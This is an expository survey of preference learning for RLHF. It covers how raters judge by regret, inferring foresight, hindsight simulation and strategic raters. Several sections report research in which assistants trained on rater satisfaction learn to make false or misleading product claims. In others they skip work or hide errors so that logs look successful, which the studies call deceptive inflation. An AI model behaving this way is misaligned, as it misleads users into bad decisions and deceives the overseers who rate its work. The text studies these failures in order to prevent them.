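An action's advantage is zero if it is the best action in the situation. Otherwise it is negative, and its size is the total reward lost by taking that action instead of the best one. For a van that gets a reward of −1 per move, driving towards the destination has an advantage of 0, driving into a wall and staying put has −1, and driving directly away has −2.

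A segment's regret is the negative of the sum of its advantages. So if raters judge by regret and engineers fit one score per step, the best-fitting scores are advantages, and the engineers mistake them for rewards.

This mistake does no damage when the advantages are exact. In every state, the best action scores 0 and all others score less, so a policy that maximises the total always takes the best action. Training also gets easier, because the score for a single action shows whether it was right. Across 100 simulated tasks, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from the advantages than from the true reward.

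The zero point causes the problem again, because a fitted advantage function may be too high or too low. If it is 1.2 too high, each correct move scores 1.2, and a five-move trip to the destination scores 6 in total. Driving into the wall scores 0.2 each time and can be repeated forever, so a van that maximises its total score never arrives. If the function is so low that every move scores below zero, a robot that ought to keep patrolling gets a higher total by ending the episode.

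Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 simulated runs on 90 small grid tasks. They compared a policy that treated the learned advantages as rewards with one that simply took the action with the highest learned advantage in each situation. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, they could predict which policy would do better from whether the best behaviour ends the episode and whether any route back to the same place had learned advantages with a positive total. In the other two, both policies were close to optimal. All the raters were simulated, and they made their judgements by regret.

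Taking the highest-scoring action avoids the problem completely, since adding a constant doesn't change which action scores highest. This is the right method if raters do judge by regret, but it would be short-sighted if the scores were ordinary rewards. A more cautious remedy is to let clips run on after the task has ended, with every extra step fixed at zero reward. The learner can use comparisons with these clips to estimate where zero lies. In the simulations, this moved the best score in each situation closer to zero, but not all the way.

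The same reasoning suggests another interpretation of chatbot training. RLHF usually maximises the score of a single reply without considering later turns of the conversation. If the score is a reward, this ignores everything the reply leads to. If it is an advantage, the rater has already allowed for the rest of the conversation, and choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. The code is identical under both interpretations. Knox and colleagues find the advantage interpretation more coherent, but it assumes raters have a good deal of foresight. If a rater didn't consider where the conversation was heading, her score lacks that information even when it is interpreted as an advantage.

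### Training raters to fit the model

Engineers can also try to change how raters answer, so that the answers fit the assumed preference model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried several ways of doing this in the delivery van task. As before, they taught everyone the rewards first.

One experiment, with 39 to 43 people per group, displayed each route's partial return or regret next to it without telling people to use the figure. This isn't possible in normal use, because calculating the figures requires the reward that the engineers are trying to learn. In another, ten people per group learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised on 18 pairs with feedback on the last 12, and then used it to judge routes. The least intrusive intervention, with nine people per group, changed only the question. The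 control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the share of answers that matched each account's prediction, with and without the intervention.

| Intervention | Partial return, control group | Partial return, steered group | Regret, control group | Regret, steered group |
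|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figures | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Teaching the rule | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Teaching the rule, then switching to a new task | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

People's answers shifted a lot towards partial return and less towards regret, partly because their untrained answers already fitted regret better. Changing a few words shifted agreement with partial return by about 10 percentage points. The statistical tests treated each answer as a separate observation, but each figure in the last three rows comes from only nine or ten people, so these effects are less certain than the tests indicate.

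The new task in the third row used a spaceship and different rewards to test whether the training would carry over, which it did only for partial return. People who had learned the regret rule found it harder to stay focused (2.4 on a seven-point difficulty scale, against 1.2 for the partial return group) and were less confident that they could work out the quantity they had been taught. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, and suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of arithmetic.

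Answers that fitted a rule more closely didn't always produce a better system. After people learned the partial return rule, their answers matched it much more often, but the rewards learned from those answers performed poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to what partial return cannot reveal. In the spaceship task, people who learned the regret rule gave answers that fitted it no better than the control group's did, but their answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often.

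The wording of a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the map where tunnels moved the van to a random exit, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped people would judge where the van ended up, including any luck. The answers shifted significantly towards regret, which leaves luck out, and only slightly towards the intended account.

One objection to these interventions is that they change people's answers without finding out what people value. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the interventions alter only how a person turns her reward function into a choice, not the function itself. They have a good case in their own experiments, because they supplied the rewards and tested whether people had learned them. They also considered whether the training had simply taught people the rewards better. If it had, the trained answers should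 have fitted both accounts more closely, but each group's answers generally fitted its own target account best.

It is harder to be sure when raters bring their own values. Someone who learns to ignore what happens after a clip may come to think that it matters less, or she may be following a rule she doesn't accept. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, people in the partial return group averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), while the regret group averaged 6.3. Training raters in partial return would deliberately make their judgement short-sighted, which is safe only if the system then adds up rewards over the whole task, so that some other comparison covers the consequences each rater left out.

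Leaving raters untrained isn't neutral either, since every interface has to include some question. The regret question was at least close to what people were already doing. A developer who wants to avoid influencing raters' answers has a reason to choose the preference model that needs the least rater training, which on this evidence is regret.

### Inferring how far ahead a person looks

A learner can instead try to estimate how short-sighted a person is. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), for people whose choices change as a temptation gets closer. They used hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 5, and a salad, whose benefits arrive one step later, is worth 8. Three steps before the doughnut, it counts for 5/4 = 1.25 and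 the salad for 8/5 = 1.6, so the person sets out for a salad. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut counts for 5 and the salad for 8/2 = 4, so the person buys the doughnut.

A constant γ never produces this reversal, because the ratio between the two discounted values stays the same as the rewards get closer. A learner that ignores discounting would infer that she likes doughnuts more. One that estimates her tastes and her discounting together can infer that she values the salad more and gave in to temptation. That inference depends on assuming that her plan reflects her values better than her purchase does, which is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

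People also look further ahead in some situations than in others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, try to infer this variation along with the reward. Their method, SC-AIRL, learns from a person's actions instead of comparisons. It builds on AIRL, in which a neural network learns to distinguish the person's actions from those of a simulated policy. That network supplies the reward, and the policy trains on this reward until the policy's actions are hard to tell from the person's.

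SC-AIRL makes three assumptions about the person. She has one reward function, however far ahead she looks. At any moment she adds up rewards over a limited number of steps h, and relies on a learned estimate for everything beyond. And h depends on the situation. The method trains a separate policy π_h for each of four depths, all with the same reward, and mixes them:

π(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) π_h(a | s).

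Here p(h | s) is the weight on depth h in situation s. During training, the program first learns the reward and the four policies with equal weights, then holds the reward and policies fixed and chooses the weights that best predict the person's actions.

Kim and colleagues applied the method to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. On episodes held back from training, SC-AIRL gave the highest probability to the person's actual action 64.7% of the time in the crossing task, compared with 54.9% for standard AIRL. In the highway task the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. Varying the depth from moment to moment accounts for only part of this gain, because a version with the same four policies but with weights fixed throughout each episode reached 61.7% in the crossing task and 67.5% in the highway task.

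Plain imitation, which predicts actions without inferring any reward, did even better, with 68.9% and 79.4%. It can't be used to learn what people value, but its higher scores mean that the three assumptions still don't fully describe how people act.

Allowing for limited foresight hardly changed the inferred reward. The rewards from SC-AIRL and standard AIRL correlated at about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 in the highway task. Rewards from repeated runs of SC-AIRL correlated only slightly more strongly, at about 0.80 and 0.87. Most of the improvement therefore comes from describing how people plan. Nobody knows the participants' true rewards, so the experiment can't show whether SC-AIRL's estimates are closer to them.

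The inferred depth is also hard to interpret. A policy with a depth of 2 still includes an estimate of what comes later, so a low depth doesn't mean that the person ignored the future. In the highway task, the measured shift in a person's depth near another vehicle was only weakly reproducible between training runs, with reliabilities of 0.17 to 0.28. This shift had a correlation of 0.42 with impulsiveness on a questionnaire, after controlling for task score. In the crossing task, the corresponding correlation was −0.25 and could easily have been chance. Kim and colleagues call the depth a proxy for foresight and suggest testing this directly by putting participants under time pressure and seeing whether the estimate changes.

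## Raters who judge before the outcome is known

Someone rating advice often can't know its results, because they depend on a decision she hasn't made yet. She has to guess the outcome, just after receiving a prediction of it from the system she is rating.

Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant whether the cheapest phone in the shop runs for two days on one charge. The listing doesn't give the battery life. She will leave without buying if the assistant admits it doesn't know, but will buy the phone if it confidently says yes. Let the phone be worth 1 to her if it lasts two days and −1 if it doesn't, and let not buying be worth 0. If 30% of such phones last two days, buying is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. But after the confident yes she might put the chance at 90%, so she expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Raters who compare the two replies at this point prefer the confident yes σ(0.8)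 = 69% of the time. A policy that starts out equally likely to give either reply, and is trained on that gap of 0.8 with β = 0.1, says yes more than 99.9% of the time.

This customer gives the battery its full weight without discounting the future, but her forecast is wrong because it came from the assistant's false claim. The claim raises her rating by raising her expectations, whereas flattery pleases a rater directly.

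### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, separate what a person expects from advice and what the advice leads to. Let s be the state of the world when the conversation ends, including facts such as the phone's real battery life. Let z be the customer's state of mind, including whatever the assistant has led her to believe. EU(s, z) is the utility she will get on average from then on, given those facts and the way someone in that state of mind behaves. Her foresight value averages this over her own beliefs b:

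foresight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s distributed as b(s | z).

The hindsight value averages it over the beliefs of a world model, a program that predicts what happens after a decision:

hindsight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s distributed as P_W(s | z_W),

where z_W is the information the world model has. Both formulas contain z, because her state of mind affects whether she buys. In the first, the advice also affects how good she thinks the phone is. For the confident reply, the foresight value is 0.8 and the hindsight value is −0.4, provided the world model has the right figure of 30%.

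How much of the aftermath a rater needs to see depends on how long the consequences last. Liang and colleagues prove a bound for a rater who sees N steps. If the reward at each step varies within a range of width w, the part she misses can change the score gap between two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) × w / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and w = 1, the possible error is 9 when N = 0, about 1.1 when N = 20 and about 0.05 when N = 50. With γ = 0.99, it is still about 60 when N = 50. The bound also assumes that the steps she sees are accurate.

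### Training on simulated outcomes

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) delays the rater's judgement until she has seen an outcome. The assistant advises a customer, who may be a person or another language model, and the customer decides whether to buy. A world model then simulates what follows, for example that a phone the customer bought dies on the first evening. The rater compares two such conversations, each shown with its outcome, and picks the one with the better service. Developers then train on these comparisons as in ordinary RLHF or DPO.

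The world model must not rely on the assistant's advice when it simulates the outcome. If it reads a conversation in which the assistant falsely promised two days of battery life, it may simulate a phone that lasts two days. If it did so 90% of the time, the fitted gap in favour of the false claim would be 0.78, almost the same as without any simulation. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so that the advice can affect the outcome only through the customer's decision.

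When the conversation is left out and the phone has a 30% chance of being suitable, the false claim wins 73% of comparisons in which the phone turns out to be suitable and 27% of the rest. It wins 41% overall, which gives a fitted gap of −0.37, and the trained policy makes the claim only about 2% of the time. A lucky outcome can still reward bad advice in a single comparison, so the method needs enough comparisons for luck to average out.

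### Satisfaction and utility in three advice tasks

Liang and colleagues tested RLHS on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each scenario offered three options, each with a price and eight features that the listing could show as present, absent or unspecified. The assistant could read the listing, but the customer had to ask about the features. Two small language models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, played the assistant. A larger Meta model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the rater and the world model. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons per task for training and 1,000 for validation, and kept another 1,200 examples for testing.

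They scored each customer's decision as follows:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying something that lacked the required feature
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid

One customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and the shop listed two, at $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the first scores 1, and buying the second scores 0.77.

The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, trained the policy on replies the policy generated during training, while DPO learned from a fixed set of comparisons.

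| Training method | When the rater judged | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable, since each bad purchase scores −1. Simulated outcomes made utility positive, but 0.18 is not much better than the zero customers would score by buying nothing. Satisfaction and utility diverged in the same way in the restaurant and course tasks.

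*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on the shopping models, measured how often the assistant claimed that a product had a feature when the listing didn't support the claim. Before training on immediate satisfaction, it did so in 20.9% of cases where the listing left the feature unspecified and in 11.8% of cases where the listing showed it was absent. After training, the figures were 84.5% and 67.9%. The assistant had mostly stopped reporting the facts, though its own probability estimates suggested that it had not become much more confused about them.

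Statements that were literally true but misleading also became more harmful. The loss of utility associated with each one rose from 0.49 points before training to 0.89 afterwards. A rater who checked the assistant's claims against the listing would miss many of these statements, but a rater who sees a bad purchase can mark the advice down without working out how it misled the customer.

The effects extended beyond the shopping conversations used for training. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after RLHS.

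### How people rated the assistants

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and one on simulated outcomes. Ten people tried each version in each of ten scenarios. Participants received a requirement, asked the assistant about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the item.

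Before the outcome was known, the ratings were almost identical, at 3.74 for the version trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the RLHS version. A company that surveyed its customers as they left the chat would have had no reason to prefer the RLHS version, even though it was better. After the outcome, the rating for the immediate-feedback version fell to 2.65, while the rating for the RLHS version was 3.71. Average utility was −0.16 for immediate feedback and 0.43 for RLHS, and the regret rates, based on returns, were 64% and 23%.

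The study is good evidence that a rating given before the outcome is known can fail to reveal bad advice, at least in a simple shop. It is weaker evidence about training on human hindsight, because a language model made all the training comparisons and people only tested the finished assistants. The participants were also spending imaginary money on an assigned requirement, and they learned the outcome within minutes.

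To check the simulated rater, a language model, the researchers asked 30 people to judge each of ten training scenarios. The majority agreed with the model every time, and the model's purchase decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, since a simulated rater that agreed with the majority only three quarters of the time would still have about a 6% chance of agreeing on all ten. A majority vote also hides disagreement, because 16 votes to 14 counts the same as 30 to 0.

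RLHS also failed in one case, where a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the trained assistant told her that only the $950 model did, so she bought it. In this version of RLHS, the simulated outcome covers only the item the customer bought, so it would show that her racks adjust but wouldn't reveal the cheaper machine to her or the rater. An "oracle" version, which reveals everything about every option, would expose the omission, but few real outcomes are that informative.

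### Raters who see only part of the work

The dishwasher rater knows how the purchase turned out but not what the assistant left out. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this kind of ignorance, where a rater judges a system's work from an incomplete record. They assume she forms a belief B about what really happened, s, from what she can observe, o, and scores the work by its expected value:

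apparent value = Σ B(s | o) × (true value of s).

In one example, an assistant installs Python, a programming language, and can then try to install NumPy, an add-on for calculations. The rater sees only a log. By default, the log records a failed NumPy installation but not a successful one, so a success looks the same as not trying. The assistant can also choose a long log that records successes, but the rater finds this log tiresome to read.

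Suppose Python alone is worth 1 point, Python with NumPy is worth 6, and a failed attempt leaves a total of 0. An attempt succeeds half the time, and a long log after a success subtracts 1 point. When a trusting rater sees a short log with no errors, she is 90% sure that NumPy is installed, so she values the work at 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5. A sceptical rater is only 10% sure and values it at 1.5.

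| What the assistant does | True average value | Apparent value, trusting rater | Apparent value, sceptical rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after Python | 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Tries NumPy with a short log | 3 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Tries NumPy with a long log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The best choice is to try to install NumPy with a short log, but neither rater's answers would teach the assistant to do so. The trusting rater trains it to skip the installation and still get credit for it. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the system looks better to the rater than the best policy would, and she overestimates it by more. The sceptical rater trains it to produce long logs she doesn't want. This is overjustification, in which the system corrects her low opinion of its work but makes the work less valuable.

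No level of trust between these two would fix the problem. Stopping after Python produces the same clean log as a quiet attempt that succeeds, with no risk of an error message, so it always looks better than trying quietly.

Lang and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally when the same events always produce the same record. If the policy that ordinary RLHF rates highest is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not tie with it, then the top-rated policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The result also covers DPO. It assumes unlimited comparisons and a rater who follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

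If engineers know what the rater believes when she sees each log, they can build those beliefs into the preference model. In the NumPy example this is enough to recover the true values, and with a simulated rater the assistant learned to install NumPy quietly. The corrected learner found the best policy in three of four test cases, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. In the failed case, the assistant could suppress error messages, and a successful installation looked the same whether or not it did. The learner could therefore infer only an average value for the two kinds of success from the rater's answers, and could settle on a reward that favoured hiding errors.

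Waiting for the outcome would help both raters in the NumPy example, because each would find out whether NumPy was available when she tried to use it. Waiting would help less when the work fails rarely or only long afterwards.

### When the simulated outcome is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate world model removes the incentive to mislead, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the customer. This holds for the incentive to distort the rater's forecast, but the assistant can still be rewarded for misleading the customer if the errors always run in the same direction. If the world model puts the chance of a two-day battery at 60% instead of 30%, buying the phone looks worth 0.2 on average, and the trained policy makes the false claim 86% of the time. If it puts the chance at 45%, the policy makes the claim 28% of the time, which is more often than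 the 2% with an accurate model but far less often than with immediate feedback.

In the shopping task, the method still worked fairly well with a weaker simulator. When Llama-2-7B served as its own world model under PPO, utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the 70B model. But the outcome being simulated was a simple fact about a product. Simulating the effects of career advice would require modelling an employer, a labour market and the person's own reactions.

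Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct a biased simulator. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) bound the error in the learned reward for a related problem, in which the learner has to infer hidden facts using an imperfect model of the world. Part of the error shrinks as people make more comparisons, but another part depends on the model's accuracy and remains however many comparisons they make.

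Simulated people can also behave differently from real ones. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained an assistant with simulated users and found evidence that what it learned carried over to real participants. However, the participants answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, and the simulation's simple model of impatience was not built to capture this. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), simulated players of the board game Othello got correct answers from an AI when they asked for solutions, as real players did, but they didn't reproduce the pattern that researchers had found when real people thought aloud. The researchers then replayed real people's messages to test cause and effect.

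### Outcomes that are slow or disputed

Developers could avoid simulation by waiting for real outcomes. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK that shows what this would involve. After a 20-minute discussion with GPT-4o about personal matters such as health, 75% of participants reported following its advice, but the advice did not improve their well-being. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers followed up after two weeks, and 60% of people had followed advice on severe or high-stakes problems. People's willingness to act on advice is therefore a poor guide to whether it helped.

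Luettgau and colleagues measured these outcomes without training a system on them. A developer who trained on them would have to wait two weeks for each label and then separate the effect of one short conversation from everything else in the person's life. Two weeks may also be too soon to judge a change of career.

People may disagree about whether an outcome is good even after they know it. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field experiment in which researchers gave some patients access to a chatbot. Those patients were less satisfied overall and less inclined to follow their doctors' advice, but the doctors found them easier to communicate with and better informed about their condition. Refusing treatment can spare a patient an unnecessary procedure or deprive her of a useful one. A rater who learns only that the patient refused can't tell which happened, and a rater who knows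 the full medical result may still weigh the risks differently from the patient.

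## One strategic rater answering a series of questions

A rater who judges every outcome correctly may still have a reason to misreport. A learner can find her values quickly by halving the range of possibilities with each question. But each answer then also determines what the learner offers next, so a strategic rater can misreport to get better offers.

### How a halving search rewards lying

Suppose an economist wants to measure a woman's attitude to risk. He asks her four times to choose between a sure sum and a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying $1 or nothing. She is risk-neutral, meaning that she values a gamble at its average payout, so the ticket is worth $0.50 to her. He first offers a sure $0.50. If she takes the money, he offers $0.25 next, and if she prefers the ticket, he offers $0.75. Each later offer is the midpoint of the range that remains. To give her a reason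 to choose carefully, he carries out one of her four choices at the end.

The table shows what she gets from three ways of answering, assuming that an honest subject takes the sure sum when she is indifferent.

| Her answers | Sums offered | Value if the last choice counts | Average value if a random choice counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Claims to prefer the ticket three times, then takes the money | 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375 | 0.9375 | 0.61 |
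| Claims to prefer the ticket twice, then takes the money twice | 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.8125 | 0.8125 | 0.67 |

If the last choice counts, three false answers nearly double her payout, and the economist concludes that she loves gambling. Choosing at random which answer counts makes lying less profitable, but she still earns more by lying than by answering honestly. The results also depend on how she breaks ties. If she answered honestly and picked the ticket when indifferent, the offers would rise to 0.75 before falling and her payout would also average 0.61, but the lie in the last row would still earn her more.

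Random payment encourages honesty when the economist fixes the whole list of questions in advance. Every question has the same chance of counting whatever the rater says, and each answer affects only what she gets if that question counts, so she can't do better than choose what she prefers each time. In a halving search, her first answer also changes the other three questions, so she may accept a worse result on the first to improve her results on the rest.

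*Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) shows, with an example about beliefs, that two questions are enough to create this problem. Suppose a man thinks there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. The learner first lets him choose between $1 if it rains and $1 if it stays dry. If he bets on rain, the learner tests how confident he is by offering $0.75 if it rains or $1.50 if it stays dry. If he bets on dry weather, the learner offers $1.50 for rain or $0.75 for dry. One of his two choices is then picked at random to be paid. He expects to earn about $0.61 by answering honestly and about $0.68 by falsely betting on dry weather and then switching to rain. A man who is 90% sure of rain should answer honestly, because he loses more on the false first bet than he gains from the better second offer.

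### Learning about risk from people who overstate

Echenique and Prasad look for ways to ask adaptive questions and still learn the truth. One method raises the sure sum in small equal steps and stops when the subject takes it. Economists often pay subjects in such experiments by carrying out one of their choices, picked at random. Suppose the sum rises by $0.10 each time. If the risk-neutral woman answers honestly, she stops at $0.50, and her payment is worth $0.50 on average. If she holds out for $1, she has a one in ten chance of getting $1 and otherwise gets the ticket, so her payment is worth $0.55 on average.

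Their solution is to let her overstate her value and then infer the true value from her answers. Let p_t be the chance that she receives the sure sum if she stops at step t; otherwise she receives the ticket. They prove that if p_t falls steeply enough from one step to the next, she overstates her value by at most one step. Learning her value to within ε then takes on the order of 1/ε questions.

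A halving search with the same payment rule needs only about log(1/ε) questions for an error of ε. For an error of $0.01, the learner divides the range into 200 steps, so raising the offer one step at a time could take 200 questions, while halving takes 8. The halving search can keep the same incentives because the payment depends only on the rater's final reported value.

The condition on p_t is very demanding because, with n steps, the chance of receiving the sure sum must shrink by a factor of more than 2n at every step. Carrying out one of t choices at random gives p_t = 1/t, which falls by at most half at each step. Under this rule, and a standard formula for how people value money, everyone who values the ticket at between $0.25 and $0.50 would hold out for the last offer, so the learner couldn't tell them apart. With 200 steps, the condition requires a factor of more than 400, and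 someone who values the ticket at $0.30 would have practically no chance of receiving a sure sum. The condition is sufficient for the proof but may not be necessary, so a slower decline might also work.

A simpler way to combine adaptive questions with honest answers is to fix the payment in advance. Before the search starts, the economist draws a sum between $0 and $1 at random and seals it in an envelope. After the search, he gives the woman that sum if it is higher than the value her answers imply, and otherwise gives her the ticket. Her answers can't change the sum. If she values the ticket at $0.50, answering honestly is worth $0.625 to her on average, while pretending to value it at $0.90 is worth about $0.55, because she would often get the ticket when the sealed sum was worth more to her.

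### Making the last choice the prize

For some other kinds of preference, Echenique and Prasad make honest answers optimal by having each answer eliminate an option. Suppose an employee has an ideal office temperature and brightness, and likes a setting less the further it is from that ideal. The learner asks her to choose between two settings, then between the winner and another setting, and so on through the whole list. She gets the final winner. She has no reason to lie, because a false answer can only eliminate a setting she likes more than the one she keeps.

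The number of comparisons in the contest grows exponentially with the number of features. With 20 levels of temperature and 20 of brightness, there are 400 settings, so the contest takes 399 comparisons. Adding 20 levels of background noise raises that to 7,999.

Echenique and Prasad have a much faster method for learning beliefs about uncertain events. The obvious approach is a halving search on the probability of each outcome, offering a choice between $1 if that outcome occurs and a sure sum. With n outcomes, this takes about n log(n/ε) questions, where ε is the permitted error (half the sum of the errors in the probabilities). But if the last choice counts, the person gains by pretending to be almost certain of whichever outcome the search reaches last, whatever he believes. People with very different beliefs would then all answer the same way, which makes the answers useless.

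Their method relies on a payment formula called the spherical scoring rule. If someone states probabilities q_1, …, q_n and outcome i occurs, the rule pays

q_i / √(q_1² + … + q_n²).

A person who values bets at their average payout does best by stating his true beliefs. A man who thinks rain is 70% likely and says so gets $0.92 if it rains and $0.39 if it doesn't, an average of $0.76 by his own estimate. If he claimed to be 90% sure, he would get $0.99 or $0.11, an average of $0.73.

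The learner asks the rater to choose between two bets, such as "$0.92 if it rains and $0.39 if it doesn't" and "$0.99 if it rains and $0.11 if it doesn't", rather than to state a probability. Each bet is the payment that the rule would give to someone with a particular belief, and both beliefs must fit all his earlier answers. His choice shows which belief is closer to his own, and the learner discards every belief that doesn't fit that choice. It then picks a new pair from those that remain, using a random direction to decide how to split them. Only his last choice determines what he is paid. By then, the remaining bets are all close to the best one for him if he has been honest, but if he has lied, he has to choose between bets that suit someone else's beliefs.

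The number of questions needed is of the order of

n^(3/2) log n × max(log(n/ε), log(1/τ)),

where τ is the most that he can gain by lying, with high probability. When ε sets the limit, this is more than the simple halving searches need by a factor of about √n log n. A contest among all possible beliefs would be far slower. With three outcomes and probabilities in steps of 0.01, it would take 5,150 comparisons, and a fourth outcome would raise that to 176,850.

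The guarantee holds only if the learner can see which outcome occurs, because the payment depends on it. The person must also value bets at their average payout and give answers consistent with some belief. A single mistaken choice can make the learner permanently rule out the person's true belief.

### Repeated pricing and patient buyers

A strategic respondent has more to gain in longer interactions. Researchers have studied such interactions in sales of online advertising space, where the same buyer may deal with the same seller thousands of times a day. In each round, the seller posts a price p for an advertising slot and the buyer accepts or refuses. This is a binary comparison, because accepting shows that the buyer would rather get the slot and pay p than do neither.

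Suppose prices run from 0 to 1 and the slot is always worth 0.8 to the buyer. A myopic buyer accepts any price below 0.8, so a halving search soon charges her almost exactly that. A strategic buyer refuses the opening price of 0.5. The search then never charges more than 0.5, so she gives up a gain of 0.3 in the first round and makes at least 0.3 in every later round. In *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014) point out that a single lie like this can ruin a halving search.

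The buyer's patience determines whether the lie is worth it. If she discounts each later round by a factor γ, her effective horizon is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ),

as long as the sales go on for long enough. This is 10 rounds when γ is 0.9 and 100 rounds when γ is 0.99.

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) proves that for any pricing algorithm there is some buyer against whom the seller's cumulative loss is at least one twelfth of her effective horizon. The loss is measured against what the seller would have earned by charging an honest buyer the best fixed price in every round. The usual benchmark, which takes the buyer's actual answers as given, would hide this loss. If she refuses every price above 0.05, 0.05 looks like the best price, and a seller who learns to charge it appears to have done well.

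For γ = 0.9, the minimum loss is about 0.8 over the whole series, and for γ = 0.99 it is about 8. Both are small over 10,000 rounds. But a fully patient buyer has γ = 1, so her horizon is the entire series, and the seller loses at least a twelfth of a unit per round on average, no matter how long they trade.

The proof turns the series into a single sale. The buyer announces a value, and a computer simulates the whole series using the best strategy for a buyer with that value. It then carries out one round chosen at random, weighting earlier rounds more heavily to match the discount. The buyer can't gain by lying, because if she announces her true value, the computer uses the best strategy for it. In a single sale where the buyer does best by being honest, no pricing rule can collect nearly the full value from every possible buyer, so the same shortfall must appear in the series.

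A seller can learn the values of even a fully patient buyer. If he posts random prices that don't depend on her answers, she has no reason to lie, and he soon learns what the slots are worth to her. Once he uses what he has learned to set prices, her answers affect what she pays, so she may gain by lying.

### Delays and penalties

One remedy is to delay using the answers. In a method by Amin and colleagues, the seller works in phases, each twice as long as the last. At the start of each phase he tests a set of prices in a fixed order, then charges the most profitable one for the rest of the phase. The buyer has no reason to lie after the tests, since those answers don't affect any later price. She can still lie during the tests, but she gives up profitable purchases immediately and benefits only later.

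The example of the buyer who values the slot at 0.8 shows how much delay is needed. Suppose that refusing a price of 0.5 costs her 0.3 now and gains her 0.3 in every round after a delay of N rounds. She gains by lying if γ^N / (1 − γ) is greater than 1. With γ = 0.9, a delay of 22 rounds is enough to make honesty better. With γ = 0.99 it takes about 460 rounds, and with γ = 1 no delay is long enough.

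Sellers can also penalise apparent lies. Mohri and Muñoz Medina keep the fast search but make the seller repeat any refused price for r rounds before lowering it. A buyer who refuses a price below her value must then pass up r profitable purchases before the price falls. Their formula implies that with γ = 0.9 and r = 50, a buyer will refuse the opening price of 0.5 only if her value is below about 0.54. With γ = 0.99, the same protection takes about 750 repeats.

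The penalty also applies to honest refusals. A buyer who values the slot at 0.4 has to refuse the same price repeatedly, and the seller earns nothing in the meantime. Even so, Mohri and Muñoz Medina prove that a version of this method comes within a factor of about log T of the smallest possible cumulative loss over T rounds. They also show that any method that starts at a high price and lowers it a little after each refusal can lose at least on the order of √T, even against an honest buyer.

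### What carries over to raters of AI systems

Here too, a rater may gain by misreporting if she knows how her answers affect later questions or the trained system and cares about those effects. A more patient rater has more reason to misreport, and the learner can't remove that motive just by collecting more answers.

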